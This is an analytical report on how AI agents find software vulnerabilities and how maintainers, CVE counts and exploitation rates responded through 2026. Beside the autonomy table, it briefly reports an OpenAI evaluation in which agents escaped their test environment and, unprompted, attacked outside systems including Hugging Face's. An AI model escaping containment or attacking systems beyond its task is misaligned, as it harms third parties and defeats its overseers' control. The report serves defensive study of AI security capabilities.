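Evaluators can now cheaply replace tests based on known flaws in open-source libraries. CVE-GENIE reproduced 73% of the library flaws it tried, with 428 successes over a year of records, or about 36 new tests a month. Memory flaws from OSS-Fuzz are also a good source because proof of each flaw already exists and a crash is easy to check, although experts still need to review the tests used to check patches.

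CVE-GENIE reproduced 45% of web application vulnerabilities, and those that need several accounts or a browser are harder to reproduce. But building a small set of test cases may not require a high success rate if someone chooses the flaws carefully. *Gingerbread House* planned 20 replacement tasks, restricted to attacks over ordinary web requests, and built all 20. An attacking agent broke into 15 of the undefended targets, including all six labelled easy and three of the six labelled hard, so the labels were a reasonable guide to difficulty.

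CVE-GENIE's success rate fell to 18% on desktop software, and it reproduced one of 13 flaws in blockchain software. ReproBench showed that firmware is harder still. For now, experts will probably have to build most of these tests, or at least get the software running before an agent takes over. Dividing the work this way seems promising because agents fail most often during setup.

Being able to replace test cases easily helps more with leakage than with saturation. A model is less likely to have memorised the answers if the tests use new library flaws each month, but the new flaws are no harder than the old ones, and a model that solves nearly all of one batch will probably solve nearly all of the next. Tests that stay hard for longer usually need a chain of connected steps, realistic defences or a target with no published flaw. None of the pipelines described here builds a whole company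 network like Zero Energy, which AISI took five months to build.

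## What happened when agents searched real software

Real software has no complete list of flaws to check an agent's findings against, so the main evidence is how many of the agent's reports the recipients or outside reviewers confirm. On that evidence, agents were finding real flaws without help by mid-2025. By late 2026, they were finding flaws in open-source software much faster than maintainers could fix them, and several projects had changed their rules for handling reports.

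### When agents began working unaided

To work out when this change happened, Lbath and colleagues mapped what AI systems have done on real software. They graded autonomy from zero to five by how much of the work a person still has to do. At level three, the agent plans and runs the whole task, but someone prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck. At level four, it completes the task without help on a target it is given, and at level five it also chooses its targets. A level counts only if most of the results hold up. Results are rated expert if they hold up as often as a human expert's, or about nine times in ten where nobody has published a human rate.

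| What the system did on real software | First system of any kind | First open-weight model, as of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found and proved flaws unaided, with most results real | June 2025 | April 2026 |
| Did so with expert accuracy | August 2025 | October 2026 |
| Did so in code that experts had examined for years | May 2026 | Not yet |
| Patched flaws unaided, with most fixes sound | October 2025 | Not yet |
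| Chose its own targets and attacked them | July 2026 | Not yet |

The June 2025 date is based on reports from the security company XBOW, whose staff reviewed them before submission. Without those reports, the date would be August 2025, when 97% of the reports from an agent that searched Android apps were confirmed. The July 2026 entry comes from an evaluation at OpenAI in which agents escaped their test environment and, without anyone directing them to, attacked several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

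An agent can count as "unaided" even if people check all of its results afterwards, and its accuracy grade doesn't account for flaws it missed. The map also records only the best system at each date, whereas maintainers receive reports of every quality. In 2025, curl's maintainers confirmed only 5% of the reports they received.

The dates could be off by a few months. AI agents drew up the map from more than 50,000 sources, and two authors then reviewed every step. In a first check of 16 recent entries, the authors agreed with the agents on only 10. They then wrote stricter scoring rules, and in the final review they agreed on the autonomy level of 107 of the 119 steps they kept.

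Open-weight models took about 10 months to follow at the lower standard of accuracy and about 14 at the expert standard. These delays are upper limits, because people may have used open-weight models successfully before anyone documented it. On twelve security benchmarks, the typical delay was about eight months. The open-weight GLM 5.3 came out four months after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. On a test of browser flaws, GLM 5.3 built complete attacks in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Restricting a model therefore seems to give defenders a head start of only months.

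### Searching one's own code

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, first had models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read risky code and point out problems. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the approach produced too many false alarms to be worth expanding. Results improved greatly once an agent could write and run a test for each suspected bug and dismiss the ones it couldn't reproduce.

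Mozilla built a bug-finding agent on top of its fuzzing systems after Anthropic sent it a batch of bug reports in February 2026. Many copies ran in parallel, each searching one source file. The rest of the pipeline removed duplicates, tracked the bugs and passed them to engineers. Mozilla says most of the pipeline has to be specific to the project, although swapping in a new model is easy once the pipeline works.

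Firefox 150 fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Some bugs from the wider effort were 15 or 20 years old. Across all its April releases Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of the 423, and about 37 came from fuzzing and other older methods, so Mozilla's own AI pipeline accounts for roughly four-fifths of the total.

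Mozilla assigns the rating from the kind of crash a bug causes, so a high rating doesn't mean that it had a working attack. An attacker usually needs several bugs to get through the browser's layers of defence. One of those layers came from an earlier design change, which Mozilla made to block a whole family of sandbox escapes instead of fixing them one at a time. In the logs, agents tried this kind of escape many times and failed.

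It is hard to say how much of the increase came from the new model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found over ten times as many bugs for Firefox 150 as Claude Opus 4.6 had for Firefox 148. But Mozilla was improving its pipeline over the same months, and it credits both the model and the pipeline. Mozilla's account doesn't give the cost of the search or the share of candidate bugs that turned out to be false. The work clearly took a lot of labour, since more than 100 people contributed code.

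The UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran weekly hackathons in which staff from nine organisations used frontier models to search the government's public code. The case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that they made 407 findings in a month for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each. They fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the findings. One of the worst weaknesses let an outsider run code on a key service's build system by posting a comment on the service's public repository.

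The cost per confirmed flaw is unknown because the case study doesn't include how many of the 407 findings were real. Some were already harmless because of other protections. If 90% were real, each real flaw would have cost about £36 in model fees. If 15% were, the figure would be about £213. Neither estimate includes the cost of staff, who checked the important findings by hand.

The teams chose their own methods. One used a chain of six agents in which each challenged the previous one's conclusions, and another ran ordinary scanners first and gave the results to a model as leads. The case study concludes that good structure matters more than the choice of model. That is plausible for scanning ordinary web services, but the hackathons weren't a controlled comparison, and finding bugs in a browser that experts have fuzzed for years may require a stronger model.

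### Searching other people's code

XBOW tested its agent on HackerOne, a platform through which organisations receive vulnerability reports from outsiders and often pay for them. By June 2025 it had sent 1,060 reports. The organisations had closed 886 of them and judged about 638 of those (72%) to be genuine. Depending on how the 174 open reports were judged, the confirmed share of all reports would end up between 60% and 77%. XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before they were sent, so the agent's own accuracy was probably lower.

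Google has been more selective. Its agent Big Sleep was one of the first to find zero-days in real software, in 2024. By October 2026 Google's public tracker listed 87 Big Sleep reports, and the recipients had fixed 82, so nearly all the reports must have been real. But the tracker can't show how many candidates Google discarded first or what the search cost, so it is better evidence that Google reports carefully than that its search is cheap or accurate.

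Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, is by far the largest of these campaigns. It gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to search their own software, while Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May the open-source scan had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities, and the model had rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real.

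The severity ratings held up less well. Only 1,094 of the 1,752 flaws, or 62.4%, were still rated high or critical after the check. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports a larger gap among flaws that maintainers had also rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. A maintainer who sorts incoming reports by the model's rating would therefore prioritize far too many.

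The partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing reported more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in their own software within about a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the false alarm rate better than human testers'. Outsiders can't check these numbers because Anthropic withholds the details until users have had time to install fixes. That is a good reason for secrecy, but Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* objects that readers have little more than Anthropic's word to rely on.

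### Selection bias in the published successes

Organisations choose which searches to write about, and they are unlikely to publish a blog post about a costly one that found little. Anthropic, XBOW and Google also sell AI tools or services. The published cases therefore probably overstate what an average search would achieve. Lbath and colleagues recommend that finders state how many targets and reports each result comes from, but few of these accounts do so fully.

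By November 2026, outside firms had checked 6,376 of Anthropic's candidate vulnerabilities, or about 17%. They gave priority to those rated high or critical, so the high share they confirmed doesn't necessarily apply to the other 83%.

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, publishes the failures of AI searches as well as the successes. In October 2025, Stenberg (2025) reported in the newsletter *Daniel's week* that the AI tools ZeroPath and AISLE had sent curl 809 potential issues, of which about 15% were real problems. In May 2026, a Mythos scan of curl produced five findings labelled as confirmed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) reports that one low-severity vulnerability was left after hours of checking.

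Curl then joined OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects at their request. The first reports arrived on 5 November, according to Stenberg's post *curl on OSS-Scanner*. A few days later, curl had published 34 reports. Six described low-severity vulnerabilities, 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, and nine were still undecided. Curl had therefore confirmed 24% of the 25 reports it had decided on.

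One reason for the difference is that no outside firm had filtered those reports. Another may be that curl has been searched unusually thoroughly, so there is less left to find. Stenberg had said in 2025 that most of the easy fixes seemed done and returns were diminishing. But a single release in October 2026 fixed 22 vulnerabilities (*Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026), so the earlier scans had not found everything.

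### Why the Glasswing tallies disagree

According to figures available in November 2026, maintainers had fixed either 629 or 217 of Anthropic's findings, out of a total of either 37,966 or 5,087. All four numbers are correct, but they count different things. Anthropic publishes a dashboard of totals and a public ledger, where it lists each finding in coded form and reveals the details later. The figures below come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026), its *About this dashboard* (2026) and a count of the ledger in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

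| Count on 2 November 2026 | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any checking |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 | Candidates that a firm has reviewed |
| Confirmed by the firms | 6,009 (94.2%) | Real flaws, even if already known or if the maintainer won't fix them |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after a firm's review and 3,225 sent directly |
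| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which a fix has since appeared |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 217 | Entries whose status is "fixed" |

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, compared the 217 with all 37,966 candidates, a ratio of 0.6%, and called the result a staggering failure. But maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported, so 629 out of 5,087, or 12%, is a fairer measure. KIberblick compared the two tallies and reached much the same view.

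The trend also depends on which count is used. Between early September and November, VulnCheck found only 15 more fixes in the ledger, while the dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629. The dashboard's total had been 97 out of 1,596, or 6%, in May, according to a mailing-list post on Openwall (2026). The ledger is a poor source for trends because Anthropic updates it in occasional batches. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reported in late July that the ledger hadn't grown since its launch, although more than 150 findings had passed Anthropic's disclosure deadline.

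VulnCheck's point about duplicates was stronger, though probably not for the reason it gave. The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a bug that matches another of its own findings, so more than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries were repeats, as one would expect when similar models search the same code many times. VulnCheck instead took the rise as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held them back.

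Maintainers had already received some of these duplicates. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that in early October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports directly to projects that had asked for them. By November, Anthropic had lowered the count to 3,225 by excluding duplicates and some withdrawn findings.

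There is separate evidence that other people sometimes find flaws before Anthropic reports them. Garrity counted 18 findings for which maintainers had released a patch before Anthropic's report. In June, VulnCheck described another case, in which AISLE had found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it.

### How many reports led to fixes

Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers fixed between 5% and 26% of the reports they received in bulk. The range was 58% to 94% for smaller, curated sets of reports and for OSS-Fuzz, which is part of many projects' normal workflow.

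| Programme | How reports reach the maintainer | Counted | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, Google's team of human researchers | Curated | 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | Curated | To October 2026 | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI system | Curated | To February 2026 | 62 | 58% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Built into the project's workflow | Within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
| syzbot, a fuzzing service for Linux | In bulk | Within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
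| Patch the Planet, run by Trail of Bits | In bulk | To November 2026 | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, checked by a firm | In bulk | To November 2026 | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | In bulk | To November 2026 | 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | In bulk | To June 2025 | 1,060 | 12% |

Differences other than curation could explain at least part of the threefold or greater gap in the share of reports fixed. The curated sets probably contain more serious flaws, and maintainers tend to fix those first. Invalid reports also lower the share fixed, since there is nothing to fix. The programmes chose different targets too, and a company with a security team can respond faster than a volunteer who maintains a library at weekends. Syzbot and OSS-Fuzz are both much older than AI agents, so both low and high shares can occur without agents.

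The age of the reports also matters. The OSS-Fuzz and syzbot figures cover the first 90 days after each report, whereas Anthropic's cover every report up to a certain date, including those that maintainers received the day before. One way to gauge how much this could explain is to compare the reports sent by 22 May with the fixes made by November. By 22 May Anthropic had sent about 467 reports that a firm had checked and 1,129 unchecked ones. By November maintainers had fixed 464 checked reports and 165 unchecked ones.

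If every one of those fixes was for a report sent before 22 May, maintainers would have fixed almost all the older checked reports but only about 15% of the older unchecked ones. Age could therefore explain nearly the whole shortfall for checked reports, though its real share is surely lower than in this extreme case. It can't easily explain the shortfall for unchecked reports, unless Anthropic later removed most of the early ones as duplicates. Curl's experience suggests that false findings and trivial bugs explain much of that shortfall.

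There are too few people to check and repair the flaws that agents find. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Anthropic says human review limits how many flaws it can report, and that it has not yet had the capacity to send some flaws it has already confirmed. It also reported in May that high and critical severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but this early average excludes bugs that were still unpatched.

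Owners who search their own code avoid part of this queue. Mozilla fixed its 271 bugs in one release, and business customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. Anthropic attributes the speed mainly to companies fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. Small outside efforts can also get most of their findings fixed. KIberblick, which runs one and attaches a checkable proof to each report, says recipients have fixed 80% of its 120 findings in 15 projects.

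A hurried fix can break working software, so faster patching carries a risk. The evidence so far is thin but fairly reassuring. Engineers had to reverse 0.53% of the fixes from the Defense Factory, an OpenAI service that patches partners' code. At that rate, about two fixes would be reversed in a month like Mozilla's April. An older study of automatic security updates to software libraries found that 3% stopped the program from building. The 0.53% figure is OpenAI's own, and it wouldn't count fixes that stayed in place but didn't remove the flaw.

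### How recipients changed their rules

Curl changed its rules for vulnerability reports several times in a year. Its cash rewards had attracted many worthless reports written with AI, and it stopped paying them at the end of January 2026. At the same time, it moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts its code. Stenberg (2026) admits in *curl security moves again* that the move was a mistake, and on 1 March curl returned to HackerOne without restoring the rewards.

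By then the reports had improved. On 11 April, Stenberg wrote in his newsletter that they were arriving at a little over double the 2025 rate. A week later he described a "high volume high quality flood", made mostly with AI. Most of the reports still weren't vulnerabilities. Of seven that arrived in one April week, the curl project confirmed one. Many other reports from this period described real bugs with no effect on security, or unclear documentation. They were better than the made-up reports of 2025, but an expert still had to spend time judging each one.

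After about four months of this, the curl team took a break from security reports in the summer and delayed the next release by two weeks to leave time for the backlog (Stenberg, 2026). A larger change came on 26 October, when curl began requiring people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, keeping only high and critical ones private (*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026). Any contributor can now help with the minor reports, but attackers can also see them before there is a fix. Reporters also have to judge severity correctly, which AI tools have done badly, although curl still accepts doubtful cases in private.

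Google's reward programme for open-source software and GitHub's bounty programme both adopted a requirement in 2026 that reports include proof. This moves some of the work from the recipient to the finder, who would have to supply the image file that triggers the bad write instead of just claiming that the flaw exists. Nobody has measured the effect. The requirement should reduce the number of invented flaws, but it would do less about reports like those curl received in April, because someone can prove that a bug is real without showing that it matters.

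Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. This rule makes sense if separate searches often find the same flaw. But if finding a bug took unusual skill or a model that few people can use, making it public could give attackers a flaw they wouldn't otherwise have had.

The PHP case of October 2026, in which three parties reported the same flaw within six weeks, is an example of the problem these rules are meant to address. At RAND's rediscovery rate, the chance of even one repeat report in that time would be only about 0.7%. Amazon's threat researchers detected attempts to exploit the flaw, known as PHP2Shell, before the agreed period of secrecy ended.

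It isn't clear whether the attackers found the flaw themselves or learned of it from someone who knew. If they found it themselves, that would favour a shorter period of secrecy, or none at all, as the Linux project has chosen. If the details leaked, it would be better to tell fewer people, which becomes harder when several finders report the flaw separately and may disagree about when to publish.

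## What public vulnerability and attack records show

The search campaigns that companies choose to describe cover a small part of the world's software, and public records cover far more. The CVE catalogue has hundreds of thousands of entries, and several organisations list the flaws that attackers are known to have used. The number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, but the most closely studied measures of how fast vendors fix flaws and how fast attackers use them barely changed. Attackers exploited more flaws than in 2025, and the number seems to have grown fastest after the middle of the year, a period that several of the analyses don't cover.

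### How many more flaws people disclosed

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records published from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count nearly quadrupled, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Every class of vulnerability contributed to the rise.

Two-thirds of the increase came from six of the organisations that issue CVE records: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel project, Chrome and Microsoft. Vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many records about their own software as a year earlier. Between 2019 and 2025, that number never grew more than 1.3-fold in a year. Third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes, published only 1.6 times as many. Lbath and colleagues infer that the owners of code have gained the most from AI discovery so far. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws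 in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that a Chrome update in July fixed 433 flaws, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier. Google itself had found 401 of those 433. Oracle's July update went from 309 fixes to 1,449.

By mid-November, the number of CVE records for 2026 was well above the central forecasts from the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of security teams. FIRST's yearly forecast, published in February, had a median of 59,427 and a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). FIRST raised the forecast to about 66,000 in June, according to Salivio's *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (2026). By 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 records. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next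 morning, according to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026).

The June forecast failed because it extended a trend that soon changed. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, explains that the revised model used daily counts up to 30 April and assumed that publication would continue in much the same way. It predicted 5,784 records for October, about a third of the actual number. The wide February interval still contained the mid-November count, but if November and December match October, the year will end at about 123,600 records, above its upper limit.

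Gamblin, who works on FIRST's forecasts, puts the February prediction at 43,757 rather than the published median of 59,427. The often-repeated claim that records were running 46% above forecast in the spring depends on the lower number. The June revision raised the published median by only about 11%.

### How much of the rise is due to AI

The most direct count of AI-found flaws is certainly too low. Lbath and colleagues counted records whose credits, or whose finders' published lists, name an AI system or its operator, and found 268 for 2025 and 2,290 for January to October 2026. That rise of about 2,000 is about 4% of the increase in all records, and in every quarter of 2026 between 2.4% and 2.8% of new records named an AI finder. But 57% of the 2026 records name no finder, and few of the rest mention a tool. Google lists its 401 Chrome finds only as reported by Google, although Chrome's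 director of engineering attributes the scale of discovery to better AI models and more investment.

Some vulnerabilities found by AI never appear in the CVE catalogue. Google researchers quoted in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) say that large cloud providers routinely fix such flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE record.

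At the other extreme, Cornelißen quotes Josh Bressers of VulnCheck as saying that AI search is driving "a majority of what we're seeing". Bressers is well placed to judge, but this is an impression, and a majority is far more than 4%. No single AI programme accounts for much of the gap. VulnCheck had credited only 442 of the year's records to Anthropic by 9 November.

Much of the growth between January and April came from assigning CVE numbers to flaws that were already known. Gamblin found that GitHub had published 4,313 records, up from 785 in the same months of 2025, as it numbered advisories that had existed only in its own database. VulnCheck's count rose from 26 to 837 as it assigned numbers to flaws that no other issuer had claimed. If the two issuers had kept adding records at that pace through October, they would account for roughly 10,800 of the 50,000 extra records, or about a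 fifth.

The monthly vulnerability count tripled in six months after Gamblin concluded in May that there was no vulnerability explosion. That conclusion was reasonable on the evidence up to April. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* (2026) describes a chart by research group Epoch AI in which 21 organisations reported about 1,500 high-severity and critical flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. The curve starts to climb in April, the month Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

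The count also rises because there is more software and because neglected open-source projects are getting their first serious reviews, as Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) points out. Neither factor is likely to triple the count between April and October. A more serious alternative explanation is that vendors began to publish flaws they used to fix quietly. CVE records can't rule this out because they don't show whether a vendor would have published the same flaw a year earlier.

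The share of records naming an AI finder stayed flat through 2026 while the total number of records nearly quadrupled. If AI were behind almost all the growth and people credited it consistently, that share should have climbed. Finders may have stopped mentioning AI as it became ordinary, or other causes may have grown just as fast. AI is probably the largest single cause of the rise since April, but nobody can reliably say what percentage of the rise it caused.

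CVE records from January to October 2026 credited 10,326 different finders, up from 3,987 a year earlier. People or groups not named in any earlier record since 2018 received 70% of the credits. That share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025, when it reached 51%. Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that people without a track record can now find vulnerabilities. Some of the change may again come from record-keeping, because backfilled advisories could also add new names.

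### Severity and age

Most of the new records describe serious vulnerabilities, at least by the usual scores. The share rated critical or high, meaning 7 or more on the standard ten-point severity scale, rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% from July to October 2026. To check whether this came from a change in who was publishing, Lbath and colleagues held the mix of issuers at its 2025 level. The share still rose, from 38% in 2023 to 42% in 2024, 46% in 2025 and 57% from July to October 2026. It was already rising by about four points a year, so perhaps a third of the 2026 increase continues an older trend.

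Trend Micro (2026) reports that the share of flaws rated critical has roughly halved as the total has grown. This is compatible with a rise in the combined share of high and critical flaws, because a large increase in flaws rated high would produce both changes. Neither measure shows how dangerous a flaw is in practice. Google's threat intelligence researchers, who use their own risk ratings, counted 131 high-risk flaws among January's disclosures and 350 among August's, an increase of 167%, but high-risk flaws were still only about 3% of the total.

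Those figures come from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers January 2025 to August 2026. In the same report, half of the flaws that AI probably found allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of the rest. Remote code execution lets an attacker run commands on a machine from elsewhere. The researchers rated 39% of the flaws that AI probably found as low risk, compared with 69% of the others, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

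The researchers think much of this difference reflects where people point the agents, since research programmes tend to have them audit infrastructure and sensitive boundaries between users' privileges. The difference therefore does not show that agents are better than people at finding dangerous flaws. Lbath and colleagues made a fairer comparison, between records that name an AI finder and other records from the same issuers, and found that about the same share were rated critical or high in both groups. This suggests that people and agents find flaws of similar severity when they search the same products.

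From July to October 2026, bugs that were at least ten years old and rated critical or high appeared 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025, depending on the kind of software. Most of this increase comes from the overall rise in records. Among bugs with a known age, the share of old ones grew by only 6 to 9 percentage points.

Researchers can tell how old most Linux kernel bugs are, because the version history shows when they entered the code, but they can do this for only 2% to 3% of bugs elsewhere. In that limited sample, Lbath and colleagues see no sign that the supply of undiscovered bugs is running out. This is some evidence that the surge won't end soon, though a first pass over old code would produce a burst of old bugs whether many or few remained. A fall in the share of old bugs after repeated searches would be a better sign of depletion, but there hasn't been time to see whether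 that happens.

### How long vendors take to fix flaws

At the Zero Day Initiative, the yearly median time from report to fix stayed within its earlier range of 96 to 119 days even as disclosures doubled. This is limited evidence that vendors are keeping up, because the initiative gives them 120 days and they may use most of that time however many reports are waiting. The median also comes from a sample of 1,417 advisories, none of which credits an AI system, so it measures how vendors handle ordinary reports during the surge.

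Because the measure includes only fixed cases, a growing backlog would not appear in it until vendors released the delayed fixes. The median for the most recent quarter was 148 days, the highest in the series and well past the deadline, which may be an early sign of such a backlog. But the data for that quarter cover only six weeks and 28 fixed cases, so a few slow vendors could have raised the median.

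Chrome now fixes vulnerabilities reported by outsiders faster than it did from 2020 to 2023. The median time was 50 days in that period, 44 days in 2025, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that name an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days, which may be because those reports contain better evidence or because Google prioritizes them. Few projects have as many staff as Chrome, and maintainers of other projects leave most of the bugs reported to them in bulk unfixed.

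Organisations also seem to be taking longer to install the fixes. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches put the median time to patch at 43 days, up from 32, according to Tenable (2026). Lbath and colleagues cite the same report as finding that in 2025 organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using.

### How many flaws attackers use

Estimates of the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit differ about sixfold. Google's researchers saw attacks on 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed from January to August 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives 1.4% for the first half of the year.

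Google and VulnCheck count different things. Google counted 141 flaws that were disclosed and exploited within the same eight months. VulnCheck divides the number of flaws it added to its list of exploited flaws in a period, whatever their age, by the number of CVE records from that period. About 30% of the 495 flaws it added in the first half of 2026 were more than a year old. VulnCheck also draws on many more sources, with 79 organisations supplying the first evidence of an attack. A third of its entries are in content management systems, mostly WordPress plugins.

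Despite these differences, the three main lists all grew:

| List of exploited flaws | 2025 | 2026 | Rise in monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 127 | 141 by the end of August | About 70% |
| VulnCheck | 884 | 1,363 by mid-November | About 80% |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 224 | 324 by 27 November | At least 45% |

The CISA numbers come from a count in KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), and VulnCheck's 2026 total from Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). All three increases are smaller than the rise in disclosures, so the exploited share looks flat or falling. In VulnCheck's data, that share fell from 2.7% in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026.

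By November the exploited share of vulnerabilities was still about 1.4%, which VulnCheck calls stable, but the total was growing rapidly, so the number exploited was too. VulnCheck added about 82 flaws a month to its list in the first half of the year and more than 190 a month from July to mid-November. In July, Business Standard reported no rise in CISA's list, but by late November that list was up 45%. Some of VulnCheck's growth may come from new sources or late evidence of old attacks, but that is unlikely to explain the rise in all three lists.

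*AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that Google's researchers recorded an average of 18 exploited flaws a month in 2026, up from 10.5, while zero-days rose from 8 to 11. The researchers attribute most of the growth to n-days. If the totals include zero-days, exploited n-days rose from about 2.5 a month to 7. They think attackers may be using AI to compare patched and unpatched versions of software and work out the flaw. August alone had 22 zero-days. They also note that with numbers this small, one vendor's release cycle or one group's campaign can change a month's total.

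Publishing an AI-found flaw can lead to attacks. An agent made by Hacktron AI discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support products. One group of attackers was using it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were using it within a week.

It is unclear whether attackers favour AI-found flaws in general. VulnCheck identified 1,061 of them and found evidence of attacks on 14, or 1.3%, which it considers about the same as the 1.4% for all flaws. However, the 1.4% includes attacks on old flaws, while the 1.3% covers only the AI-found set. Comparing that set with new flaws is fairer, though rougher. VulnCheck's data imply about 35,000 new records in the half-year, and it added 191 flaws that attackers had used within 31 days of publication and another 156 that they had used within a year. The attack rate for new flaws is therefore about 0.5% if only the first group counts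 as new, or 1% if both do. By this measure, attackers used AI-found flaws somewhat more often, but 14 cases are too few to be confident, and agents may have searched more popular targets. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) adds that the large AI search programmes began only in April and May, so most of their finds had little time to attract attackers.

More than half of new records are now rated critical or high, while attackers use perhaps one flaw in a hundred, which matters to anyone deciding what to patch first. In June, CISA dropped its fixed patching deadlines and told organisations to start with flaws that attackers are using and with machines exposed to the internet. In some cases, they must patch within three days.

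### Why measures of attack speed disagree

Depending on the source, attackers in 2025 and 2026 took several days to exploit a flaw, took months, or began before there was a patch:

| Source | Start and end of the measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record to CISA listing, only for flaws listed within 90 days | Median of 2 to 5 days every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| VulnCheck | CVE record to first evidence of an attack, for flaws of any age | Median of 120 days in 2025 and 80 in the first half of 2026 |
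| Mandiant | Patch to first observed attack | Mean of 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 5 in 2023 and −7 in 2025 |

Mandiant's figure is a mean, which a few extreme cases can dominate. Suppose attackers first used one flaw 60 days before its patch and four others 1, 2, 4 and 18 days after theirs. The mean time from patch to first use is −7 days, but the median is 2 days. A negative mean doesn't imply that the typical attack comes before the fix. Most of the fall in Mandiant's series had also happened by 2023, before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software.

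VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days to 80, but the share of flaws exploited within a month of publication barely changed. Attackers had used 38.0% of the flaws it added in 2025 within 31 days of publication, compared with 38.6% of those it added in the first half of 2026. The share more than a year old fell from 36% to 30%, while the share between one month and one year old rose. The median therefore fell because attackers turned from very old flaws to moderately old ones.

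The proportion of flaws that attackers used on or before publication day also shows no steady trend. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives 23.6% for 2024 and 29.0% for 2025, and the proportion fell to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. Using CISA's list, Lbath and colleagues found a proportion between 24% and 30% in every year from 2022.

Recorded Future, a security company, says the average time to exploit a flaw fell from 72 hours to 24 between 2025 and 2026. Business Standard, which quotes the figure, doesn't say which flaws it covers or from what point the time is measured, so it is hard to compare with the other figures.

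The date when exploit code is first published is weak evidence of when attackers had a working exploit. Much of the recent growth in published exploits is AI-generated code, and some of it doesn't work, according to VulnCheck (2026). The median time from the CVE record to the first public exploit code was 5 days in 2026, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025, but this increase doesn't reliably show that attackers became slower.

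### Two readings of the flat attack times

Lbath and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why the time to attack has not shortened, though they think the records can't yet distinguish between them. One is that defenders have handled more findings, and more severe ones, without slowing down. The other is that attackers are not yet using agents at scale, or are using them in ways the lists don't capture.

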